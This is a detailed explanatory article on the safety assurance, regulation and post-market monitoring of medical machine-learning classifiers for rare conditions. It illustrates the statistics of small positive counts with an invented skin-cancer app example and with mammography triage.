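*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case while developing a machine learning component. AMLAS has six stages, each ending with an argument pattern, a template of claims, assumptions and evidence that the developer fills in for the product.

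**Stage 1, scoping,** defines what the component must do within the wider system. For a cancer screening tool, Hawkins and colleagues ask how closely an independent clinician checks the output. Such checks can justify a weaker requirement for the classifier, but nobody checks the lesions that the phone app does not flag.

The argument at this stage assumes that an earlier hazard analysis found the right safety requirements. That assumption is weak for a disease that few people on the team have seen. Even specialists overlook hazards. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a prostate cancer tool whose developers found hazards after deployment that they had not identified during design. In one, the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue, a case that would count as a success when calculating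 sensitivity.

**Stage 2, requirements,** turns the safety goal into measurable targets. In their stop sign detector example, Paterson and colleagues start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, set for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. They arrive at a requirement to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames.

A car can find each sign in any of many frames, but the app may have only one photograph, and a network that misses an unusual melanoma once will probably miss it in the next photograph too. A 5% miss rate per image is therefore close to a 5% miss rate per patient. Comparing the app with doctors is also difficult, because any estimate of doctors' sensitivity for a rare disease is based on equally few cases.

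Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers often treat requirements as implicit in the data, which is a particular problem for rare events. If a network is trained on 73 dermatofibromas and a few nodular melanomas, nothing in the data indicates which class matters more.

**Stage 3, data management,** covers whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To check completeness, Hawkins and colleagues count combinations of conditions. Their example has 16,856 combinations, from 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. Four subtypes of melanoma, six skin types, three body regions and two cameras would give only 144, but a fifth of HAM10000 has 223 melanoma images, fewer than two per combination even if they were evenly spread.

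When perfect balance is impossible, the developer has to record the imbalance and justify using the data. Another solution is to merge scarce classes, as Paterson and colleagues do in their road-sign example by combining several wildlife warnings into one class. This is reasonable if all the signs require the same response from the car. A skin app could likewise merge dermatofibromas with other benign growths. Merging nodular melanoma with the other melanomas would also improve the balance, but it would hide the subtype that most needs its own test.

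Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a retinal model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

**Stage 4, model learning,** covers how the developer trains candidate networks and chooses between them. If several networks meet the minimum for every class, Hawkins and colleagues leave the choice to a judgement about which class matters most. But for a rare class, the measured differences between candidates may be mostly due to chance.

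The paper's own example has this problem. A network for retinal referrals labelled urgent cases "routine" 13 times, and one specialist did so 20 times. The paper presents the network as better at avoiding this error. If the two were equally prone to the error and made their mistakes on different patients, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The evidence for a difference would be stronger if most of the mistakes were on the same patients.

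**Stage 5, verification,** tests the chosen network on data the development team has never seen. These data do not need to be balanced. Paterson and colleagues recommend including extra examples of difficult but realistic cases, so a developer can add many rare cancers.

AMLAS also allows formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network has some property. Current methods can prove, for example, that changing the pixels of one photograph by less than a given limit will not change the label the network assigns to it. Such proofs do not cover a melanoma that looks different from those in the photographs.

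**Stage 6, deployment,** checks that the network still meets its requirements on the real device and in real use. Paterson and colleagues would rerun the verification after rounding the weights for a smaller computer. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest a trial period, such as six months in a hospital where clinicians can override the system. A trial with 5,000 lesions, 1% of them melanomas, would include about 50 melanomas, perhaps five of them nodular. It could reveal problems with cameras or instructions but would provide little evidence about sensitivity for nodular melanoma.

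AMLAS specifies where a safety case needs evidence, but not how much. Its data argument, for instance, rests on the claim that the data are "sufficient", which the developer has to justify. Paterson and colleagues list precise safety metrics and the justification of data requirements among their open questions.

### NHS advice and two manufacturers

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, adapts AMLAS to healthcare. It cautions that high performance is not the same as safe performance. A model can be very accurate on the typical form of a condition, but if the data contain too few rare conditions, its high score is unlikely to hold for them. NHS Digital uses "rare conditions" to mean lesser-known variants of a condition, so the warning applies to nodular melanoma even when the test set contains many melanomas.

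The guidance recommends using several metrics, justifying each one, and including unusual cases in the data. It also recommends involving health professionals in the hazard analysis and lists techniques for it. In one, the Structured What If Technique, a team asks questions such as "what if the lesion has no pigment?" The guidance gives no minimum number of cases for a rare condition, so a manufacturer could follow it and still base a claim about that condition on ten patients.

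Some manufacturers had been inferring safety from performance scores. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practice of two companies, holding three one-hour workshops with each. One company's network served as a second reader of mammograms, and the other's model predicted which patients would need unplanned care. Both companies understood the idea of starting from hazards in the whole system, but neither explicitly derived its model's requirements from those hazards.

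The second company aimed for an AUC above 0.80 and no false negatives for extreme events such as death. The value of the false-negative target depends on the number of deaths in the test data. If a model misses none of ten deaths, its true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. The company also said that extra verification data might be hard to obtain and that engineers could regard safety as additional work.

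Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare if it comes with extra guidance, and called for more thought about whether metrics hold for rare conditions. Their review covered only two companies, and its authors included employees of both and one of the developers of AMLAS. It is therefore better evidence of how manufacturers work than of whether the method makes products safer.

### A safety case for the phone app

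Suppose the developer wants to claim that adults can safely use the app at home to decide whether a pigmented lesion needs a doctor's attention. The main hazardous situation is that someone with skin cancer follows advice not to seek care. Before the test, the developer sets a requirement for each kind of lesion, and each requirement must hold with 95% confidence.

The hypothetical test uses photographs from specialist centres and app users. The developer used none of these photographs to train the network or choose thresholds. Each patient contributes one lesion. The test runs the final, compressed network on the phones that users will have.

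| Lesion | Harm from an error | Requirement | Correct advice in the test | Lower limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, not nodular | spread, death | over 95% referred | 388 of 400 (97.0%) | 95.2% | yes |
| Nodular melanoma | rapid spread, death | over 95% referred | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 77.4% | **no** |
| Basal cell carcinoma | local damage, larger operation | over 90% referred | 142 of 150 (94.7%) | 90.6% | yes |
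| Benign lesions | needless visit or biopsy | over 80% not referred | 4,200 of 5,000 (84.0%) | 83.1% | yes |

The lower limits are one-sided 95% limits, calculated with the exact method used earlier for small counts. Dermatofibroma has no separate row because the requirement for benign lesions covers it. A complete case would also need rows for actinic keratosis and squamous cell carcinoma.

The app referred 94.7% of both nodular melanomas and basal cell carcinomas, but there were only 19 nodular melanomas, so the result is compatible with the app missing more than one in five of them. If the developer had combined all melanomas, the app would have referred 406 of 419, with a lower limit of 95.1%, and the safety case would have passed.

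Some doubt remains even where the app met its requirements. Melanomas from specialist centres may be more advanced than those users photograph, and few patients at these centres may have dark skin. The safety case should state these doubts beside the claims they affect.

### Options after a failed requirement

ISO 14971 ranks the ways to control a risk. The best is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, followed by protective measures, and then by warnings and instructions. Van Vroonhoven writes that if the risk is still unacceptable and the benefits do not outweigh it, the manufacturer has to change or abandon the device, or restrict its intended use.

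**Collecting more cases** is the most direct response. Adding to the 19 lesions until the result passes would bias the test, so the developer needs a new test of fixed size, such as one that uses 124 nodular melanomas and allows at most two misses. Five centres that each see 20 a year would take about 15 months to collect them. An app with a true sensitivity of 97% would usually fail this test, so the developer may need to improve the network first.

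**Narrowing the intended use** works only if users can recognise the excluded cases. Users cannot follow the instruction "Not for nodular melanoma", because they do not know what they have. The app could instead exclude lumps that are raised, firm and growing, as nodular melanomas often are. But some users will photograph such lumps anyway. Under ISO 14971, this is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer has to plan for.

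Abstention and referral can enforce the same limit. Before taking a photograph, the app could ask whether the lesion is a raised lump that has grown in recent weeks, and refer everyone who answers yes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 lesions are melanomas, ten of them nodular. The app already refers 16% of the benign lesions, leaving about 8,300 unreferred. If users answer yes for 2% of those, the question adds about 166 visits.

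The question would find between 0.5 and 2.3 more nodular melanomas if it caught every one that the classifier missed. The smaller figure uses the measured miss rate and the larger one uses its upper limit. Each additional melanoma found would require roughly 70 to 320 extra visits. This is too many if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but a fast-growing melanoma may justify a higher ratio. The developer would need evidence that patients with nodular melanoma answer yes. Medical records may help, since doctors often note growth even when there is no suitable photograph.

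A second reader could check every lesion that the app does not refer. Laher and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement in breast screening, where software replaces one of two human readers. If the app and a dermatologist each missed 20% of the cases of a cancer, and their misses were independent, together they would miss 4%. They will probably miss many of the same cases, though, because both can misclassify a nodular melanoma without dark pigment as harmless.

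**Not releasing the app** is the remaining option, and it can also harm patients, because some people with nodular melanoma would not see a doctor without it. If everyone follows the app's advice, it leaves these patients worse off as a group when its sensitivity is lower than the share who would have seen a doctor anyway. At the lower limit of 77% sensitivity, the app would do net harm if that share were above 77%, which is possible for a lump that grows quickly or bleeds. The developer therefore needs to know how many of these patients would see a doctor without the app, and no image dataset records this.

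### Whether a clinician covers the gap

A doctor can correct the phone app's false alarms but not its missed melanomas, because the doctor sees only the lesions that the app refers. Developers therefore cannot argue, as they sometimes do, that a missed rare disease matters less because a clinician makes the final decision. A dermatologist hired to check the remaining lesions would review about 8,300 harmless ones and three melanomas, or one melanoma in about 2,800 images.

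People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar difference among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. The session also differed from normal work in that no patient's care depended on it, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

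An earlier paper, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), seems to contradict this. Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence of chest abnormalities between 2% and 28% and found no significant change in radiologists' AUC. But rarity may mainly make radiologists demand stronger evidence before calling a case positive. That would increase their misses without changing their AUC, as raising a classifier's threshold does.

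Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, is a separate problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 46% correctly. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good classifier's would be, and users of a more reliable tool might be even less alert to its errors.

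A missing alert can also mislead readers. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues found that readers using detection software did worse on cancers the software had failed to mark than readers working without it.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested doctors on the seven HAM10000 diagnoses. The doctors' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the probabilities from a good network. Deliberately wrong advice misled doctors at every level of experience, including experts.

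A safety case that relies on doctors therefore needs evidence of how often they catch the cancers that the classifier misses. The app missed 13 of the 419 melanomas in the invented test, and only one of those was nodular. To show with 95% confidence that doctors catch more than 80% of the app's misses, the developer would need at least 14 missed cases, even if the doctors caught every one. Asking 20 doctors to read the same nodular melanoma would show how much they differ but would still cover only one patient. The doctors in the test should also see the app's output and a realistic share of harmless lesions, since both affect how many cancers they miss.

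Doctors can avoid some of the bias by recording their own diagnosis before they see the classifier's. This does not remove the prevalence effect, which also affects airport security staff. Airport scanners insert artificial images of weapons among real bags. A clinic could similarly add images of known melanomas to real cases to measure how many its readers miss, as long as it keeps these test images out of patients' records.

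### Criticism of safety cases

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The invented test illustrates the risk of confirmation bias, because a team that wanted to release the app could report that it detected 406 of 419 melanomas and truthfully say that it met the requirement.

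The best-known bad safety case was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had failed to identify the fire risk. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. A manufacturer that assumes its network is safe could fill in every AMLAS template the same way.

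Defenders reply that a safety case can include the search for reasons why it is wrong. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask developers to record and answer possible "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. One obvious defeater for the melanoma claim is that sensitivity may be lower for a subtype, and checking this would have exposed the problem with nodular melanoma. Haddon-Cave also recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

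Shorter documents would also address the complaint about extra work. In the review by Laher and colleagues, one company proposed that engineers log only changes to the steps that most affect performance, and both companies felt software should keep most of the logs. For a rare class, the most useful pages are probably those that list the number of cases, the misses and the lower limit for each dangerous disease.

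Evidence that safety cases reduce harm from medical AI is thin. A project by the University of York and its partners found little published literature to support effective assurance of AI health products. Paterson and colleagues report that teams have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment system, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These applications show that the method is workable but don't show whether it prevents injuries.

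Confirmation bias and careless paperwork can affect any safety review, not just a safety case. An independent reviewer can counter both, but only with enough detail. A reviewer of the phone app who sees only the combined melanoma result cannot see poor performance on a single subtype, so the developer has to provide results for each subtype, including those with only a few cases.

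## What regulators ask for and what can be monitored after release

Medical device regulators are independent and can keep a product off the market, so they could insist on separate results for nodular melanoma. US, EU and UK regulators all expect manufacturers to test devices on patients like those they are meant for, but none sets a general minimum number of cases per diagnosis. Monitoring after release can fill part of this gap, but one hospital sees so few cases of a rare disease that a large fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed for years.

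### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a moderate-risk device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If the older device was tested on few cases of a rare disease, matching its performance is little evidence of how well the new device identifies that disease.

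The FDA's most detailed advice for these products is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even the final version will contain only nonbinding recommendations.

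In the draft, FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the severity, subtypes and spectrum of disease in their data. It says test images should generally come from different sites than the training images, and suggests using at least three geographically diverse US sites. It warns that devices of this kind may need a higher proportion of US patients in their tests than other devices. A developer could train the skin classifier on HAM10000's Austrian and Australian images, but would need new test images for a US application.

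The manufacturer should set the success criteria before the test and judge the main results by two-sided 95% confidence intervals. A percentage without an interval is generally not acceptable. For the invented phone app, which referred 18 of 19 nodular melanomas, the two-sided interval has a lower limit of 74%, slightly below the one-sided limit of 77% in the safety case.

However, the draft has a large gap for rare subtypes. A manufacturer that claims a specific performance in a subgroup has to test enough patients to support the claim. Without such a claim, the agency asks only for "reasonable numbers" in each subgroup. The app's developer could therefore claim good sensitivity for melanoma as a whole and report the 19 nodular cases as a supplementary result. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid subgroup claims, which require testing more patients.

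Agency reviewers could still object, because the draft acknowledges that good overall results can hide poor results in a subgroup, and that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. But if a subgroup's results come from only 19 patients, reviewers cannot tell whether performance there is poor.

For software that rejects poor photographs, FDA also recommends recalculating the results as if the network had failed on every rejected image. The draft compares two imaginary phone apps that diagnose skin disease with the same network. The app with the stricter quality filter appears more accurate because some of the images it rejects are good photographs of difficult cases. If an app rejects 20 of 200 melanoma photographs and flags 171 of the other 180, its sensitivity is 95% without the rejected images and 85.5% with them counted as failures. An app that sends users to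 a doctor whenever it rejects their photograph would do better than 85.5% if those users go.

### Positive counts in public summaries

After authorising a device, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence. The draft includes a sample summary with a model card, a short structured description of a model and its performance. For a rare class, the most useful figure in the summary is the number of positive cases used to calculate each sensitivity.

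IDx-DR, which FDA authorised in 2018, detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye without a specialist reading them. Its main trial had usable results for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The system flagged 173 of the 198, a sensitivity of 87% (95% interval about 82% to 92%). Although 198 is a respectable number of positive cases, it combines moderate retinopathy with the advanced stages that threaten sight soonest. If 20 of the 198 had proliferative disease and the system found them all, the 95% interval for its sensitivity at that stage would still extend down to 83%.

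### What US manufacturers must monitor

US manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to their devices. A missed cancer will be reported only if someone connects the later diagnosis with the classifier's earlier output. FDA also expects manufacturers to watch for changes in performance, which it says can result from shifts in disease prevalence or in the input images. It generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application, but it can require one for high-risk devices, or for a new type of device that has no equivalent on the market.

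The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress ordered the agency to assess its authority to oversee the performance of AI devices after deployment. Some stakeholders want the agency to have new powers, while others consider its existing ones adequate and flexible.

### Two EU laws

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, or higher if an error could cause serious harm. A phone app for skin cancer therefore needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to certify devices. As adopted in 2017, the regulation requires the manufacturer to specify and justify how much clinical evidence is enough, so nineteen nodular melanomas could be enough if the notified body accepts the justification. The regulation also requires a plan for collecting data after release and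 regular safety reports.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in devices that a notified body must assess. Their data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, but the law does not define "sufficiently" for a diagnosis with few cases. The duty to keep automatic logs may matter more for rare diseases. When a doctor diagnoses a melanoma, a reviewer can use the log to check whether the app had examined the lesion a year earlier and what advice it gave.

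These duties do not yet apply because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The skin app would fall under this date. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for systems in the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

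Device manufacturers had lobbied to meet the AI Act's requirements through the device regulation alone. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), confirmed that the lobbying failed, although industrial AI won an exemption. The European Commission will be able to waive particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones.

### Proposals in the UK

UK rules may change more, but so far there are only recommendations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published an expert commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, on 10 September 2026. The government will respond separately.

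The National Commission into the Regulation of AI concluded that current rules suit unchanging products that a regulator can assess once. Its proposals, summarised in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, would have manufacturers report performance more often and follow a set process for reporting when it deteriorates, with fines for those that break the law. The commission also noted that many manufacturers place their own AI products in the lowest risk class, and that some of these products may need more than self-registration. No outside body checks how many positive cases are in the data behind a self-registered product.

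Staged authorisation is the most promising proposal for rare classes. A product would first go to healthcare providers that can manage its risks, and the evidence they collect would support full authorisation. At a prevalence of 0.1%, six hospitals that each perform 10,000 scans a year would together see about 60 patients with the disease annually, roughly the number needed to show a sensitivity above 95% if the classifier misses none. A radiologist would have to read every scan during this stage, because otherwise patients would be exposed to the risk being measured.

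### Ten positives a year

Monitoring by a single hospital is much weaker. With 10,000 scans a year and a prevalence of 0.1%, about ten patients have the disease. Suppose the hospital investigates the classifier whenever it counts three or more misses in a year. If exactly ten patients have the disease and the true sensitivity is $s$, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}(1-s)^k\,s^{10-k}$$

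When sensitivity is 90%, as expected, an alarm set at three misses a year goes off falsely in 7% of years. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the classifier misses three times as many patients, but the alarm goes off in only 62% of years. Setting the alarm at two misses would detect the fall in 85% of years but raise the false alarm rate to 26%. The number of patients also varies from year to year, which raises the three-miss rule's false alarm rate to 8% and lowers its detection rate to 58%.

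More positive cases help a great deal. In the table, each alarm level gives a false alarm rate of about 7% when sensitivity is 90%:

| Positive cases | How to get them | Alarm at | Chance of alarm at 80% sensitivity | Chance of alarm at 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one hospital, one year | 3 misses | 32% | 62% |
| 30 | one hospital, three years | 6 misses | 57% | 92% |
| 100 | ten hospitals, one year | 15 misses | 92% | over 99% |

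After three years of monitoring, a single hospital can detect a fall in sensitivity to 70% fairly reliably, but by then the classifier will have missed about nine patients, compared with about three without the fall.

Hospitals can track other measures every day, such as the share of scans that the classifier flags, but this share barely changes when sensitivity for a rare disease falls. At 95% specificity, the classifier flags about 509 of 10,000 scans when its sensitivity is 90% and 507 when it is 70%. Chance alone moves the yearly total by about 22. A fall in specificity from 95% to 94% would add 100 flags, which the hospital would probably notice.

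Daily figures are still useful because a new scanner or a software error might change the scores of healthy and sick patients alike, and the hospital would see the change within days. Some manufacturers now supply monitoring tools. Lunit, for example, offers breast imaging centres a continuous view of how its AI performs and how their screening statistics develop (*Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Such a tool would not reveal that the classifier had become worse at detecting one rare cancer while its other scores stayed the same.

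### Misses that come to light late or never

The alarm rates above optimistically assume that the hospital learns of every miss within the year. Flagged patients have further tests within weeks, but a patient the classifier missed, and whose scan nobody else read closely, may not get a diagnosis until symptoms appear, perhaps years later and at another hospital.

If half of the misses are discovered in time, the three-miss alarm detects a fall to 70% sensitivity in 18% of years instead of 62%. False alarms also drop to about 1%, so the monitoring looks reliable. A hospital that counted only patients diagnosed after a flag would always calculate a sensitivity of 100%. Statisticians call this verification bias because the test result determines which patients have their diagnosis verified.

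One remedy is to have a specialist re-read a random sample of unflagged scans, but this is slow when the disease is rare. If about 9,500 unflagged scans include three missed patients, re-reading 500 gives a 15% chance of finding at least one of them. Re-reading scans that scored just below the threshold should find more misses per hour, but would overlook an unusual form of the disease that the network scores far below it.

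Starting from the diagnoses is probably more efficient. Each year the hospital could take every confirmed case, only about ten, from its pathology records and a regional cancer registry, then look up how the classifier had scored the patient's earlier scans. The hospital would need stored scores, a record of which software version produced them, and permission to link the records. It would also have to allow for the time between scan and diagnosis, since a cancer that appears 18 months after a scan may not have been visible on it.

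All of this is harder for the phone app, because a user who follows its advice not to see a doctor leaves no medical record and may never contact the developer again. The developer could ask users for consent to link their results to a cancer registry, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Without such a link, complaints are the main source of information about missed melanomas, and the developer cannot calculate a miss rate from them because nobody knows how many melanomas the app examined.

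### Pooling and accreditation

Hospitals that use the same classifier can combine their cases. As the table shows, ten hospitals together could detect a fall to 80% sensitivity within a year, while one hospital usually could not. Pooling also provides more cases of each subtype. If 10% of patients with the disease have a dangerous variant, one hospital sees about one such patient a year and ten hospitals see about ten.

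However, a combined total can hide a failure at one site. Suppose sensitivity falls to 70% at one of the ten hospitals, perhaps because of a new scanner, and stays at 90% at the others. The pooled alarm then goes off in only 21% of years, compared with 62% for that hospital's own three-miss rule. Using both alarms would help, but a hundred hospitals with separate rules would produce about seven false alarms a year, and someone has to investigate each one. Hospitals may also run different versions or thresholds, so pooling their results would combine what are effectively different devices.

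In the US, the American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a registry that tracks how AI products perform in practice. AHRA, the association for imaging managers, says the registry also benchmarks that performance. A registry that treats the radiologist's report as the truth will undercount missed rare diseases because, as with a test set, it can't identify cases that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

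The ACR also offers a calculator that it says predicts how a commercial product will perform at a practice's own disease prevalence. The calculator helps estimate false alarms but cannot detect a loss of sensitivity.

On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) announced an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. The programme covers how facilities choose, install and oversee AI products, including local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Ten pilot sites will begin in early 2027, as Jeffries (2026) also reports in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. ACR confirms that the programme builds on a practice standard its council approved earlier in the year.

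The college will accredit facilities, not algorithms, so its approval will not mean that a product detects a rare disease reliably. A facility might run 2,000 of its own recent scans through a new classifier as an acceptance test. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about two of those patients would have the disease. The test would reveal technical faults and an unexpected number of false alarms, but the facility would have to add known cases from its archive to check sensitivity.

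Accreditation may help rare classes indirectly, because accredited facilities have to keep an inventory of the AI they use and monitor it continuously, and a registry needs such records before it can pool data. An earlier ACR recognition scheme had 22 health systems with 965 facilities, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. If 50 such facilities each ran the same version of a classifier on 10,000 scans a year, together they would see about 500 patients with a disease at 0.1% prevalence.

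### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Monitoring becomes more important when software makes the final decision. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for AI that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at it. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), the certificate covers only organised screening programmes, not women with symptoms, and only examinations that the AI classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads all remaining examinations. The device is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class.

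This design is safer for rare findings than a classifier that has to identify the disease. An unusual cancer does not need its own label, because any image that does not look clearly normal goes to a person. The network can still miss a rare cancer that resembles normal tissue, or one that it scores as normal with unwarranted confidence.

Evidence for the autonomous mode is less direct than the certificate may suggest. The company's main study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, and the company's press release, VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening*, presents the study as an important part of the evidence. But as Constantin points out, PRAIM tested a different mode, in which the AI supported radiologists. Old examinations can show how many known cancers the AI would have cleared, but not how radiologists perform when they see only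 the remaining scans, where cancer is more common. Radiologists might even do better on those scans, given how people respond to prevalence.

Vara attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system. The system sets each site's operating threshold and tracks changes in mammography equipment and daily performance signals (AuntMinnieEurope, *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*). If a site's safety measures leave their set limits, autonomous reporting can stop automatically and the examinations go back to radiologists (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review*). An automatic stop protects well against a faulty scanner or a sudden shift in scores. Missed cancers take longer to show up, because most European programmes invite women every two years and a cleared woman may not be tested again until her next invitation.

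Breast screening has the great advantage of volume. MedTech Dive reports that more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany run on Vara's software. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared examinations contains a cancer, a programme would need about 30,000 cleared examinations with complete follow-up and no cancers found. A national programme could clear that many quickly, but the follow-up would take years.

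The numbers are much smaller for a rare type of breast cancer. If 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer and 1% of the cancers are of one unusual type, 250,000 screenings would include about 15 women with that type. A site that screens 2,000 women a month would see one about every eight months. Only data pooled across sites could show whether the AI tends to mark these cancers as normal.

Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately, because adoption depends on national guidelines. In the meantime, programmes could run the AI alongside normal double reading, without showing its results to the readers, and record which cancers it would have reported as normal.

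### Updates that harm a rare class

Manufacturers can also change a classifier by retraining it. A 2022 US law lets an application include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025, again as recommendations. In the UK, *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed on the need to consider how monitoring after release fits into these plans.

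A plan protects a rare class only if it includes a test for that class. For example, a test set might have 59 patients with a rare disease and 5,900 without it. The old network finds 55 of the 59. The retrained network finds 50, because it misses seven cases the old one found and finds two the old one missed, but it also raises 59 fewer false alarms. Accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points, while sensitivity for the disease falls from 93% to 85%.

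A rule that blocks an update only if it is "significantly worse" on the rare disease would allow this one, because two equally good networks would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to two by chance 18% of the time. It is safer to require each new version to meet the original minimum sensitivity with the same confidence.

Reusing the same cases also weakens that test. If a manufacturer tests ten updates on the same 59 positive cases, and each update has a true sensitivity of 95% with independent errors, the chance that at least one update detects all 59 is about 40%. The manufacturer therefore needs a supply of new positive cases and must keep some of them out of training to use for testing.

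Retraining on clinical data can also reinforce the network's mistakes. If a hospital has ten patients with the disease and the classifier flags seven, the three it missed may enter the next training set labelled "healthy". These patients are likely to have the forms of the disease that the network already handles worst, and retraining with the wrong labels would lower their scores further. Before retraining, the manufacturer should wait for late diagnoses and correct the labels.

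The old and new versions can run side by side for a while before the switch. Patients whom both versions miss do not affect the difference between them, so doctors need to establish the diagnosis only where the two disagree. This avoids much of the problem of missing diagnoses. However, at one hospital the versions might disagree on only one or two sick people in a year, so the comparison also has to run at many hospitals. Each hospital should keep the old model file so it can switch back the same day if the new version starts missing cases that the old one found.
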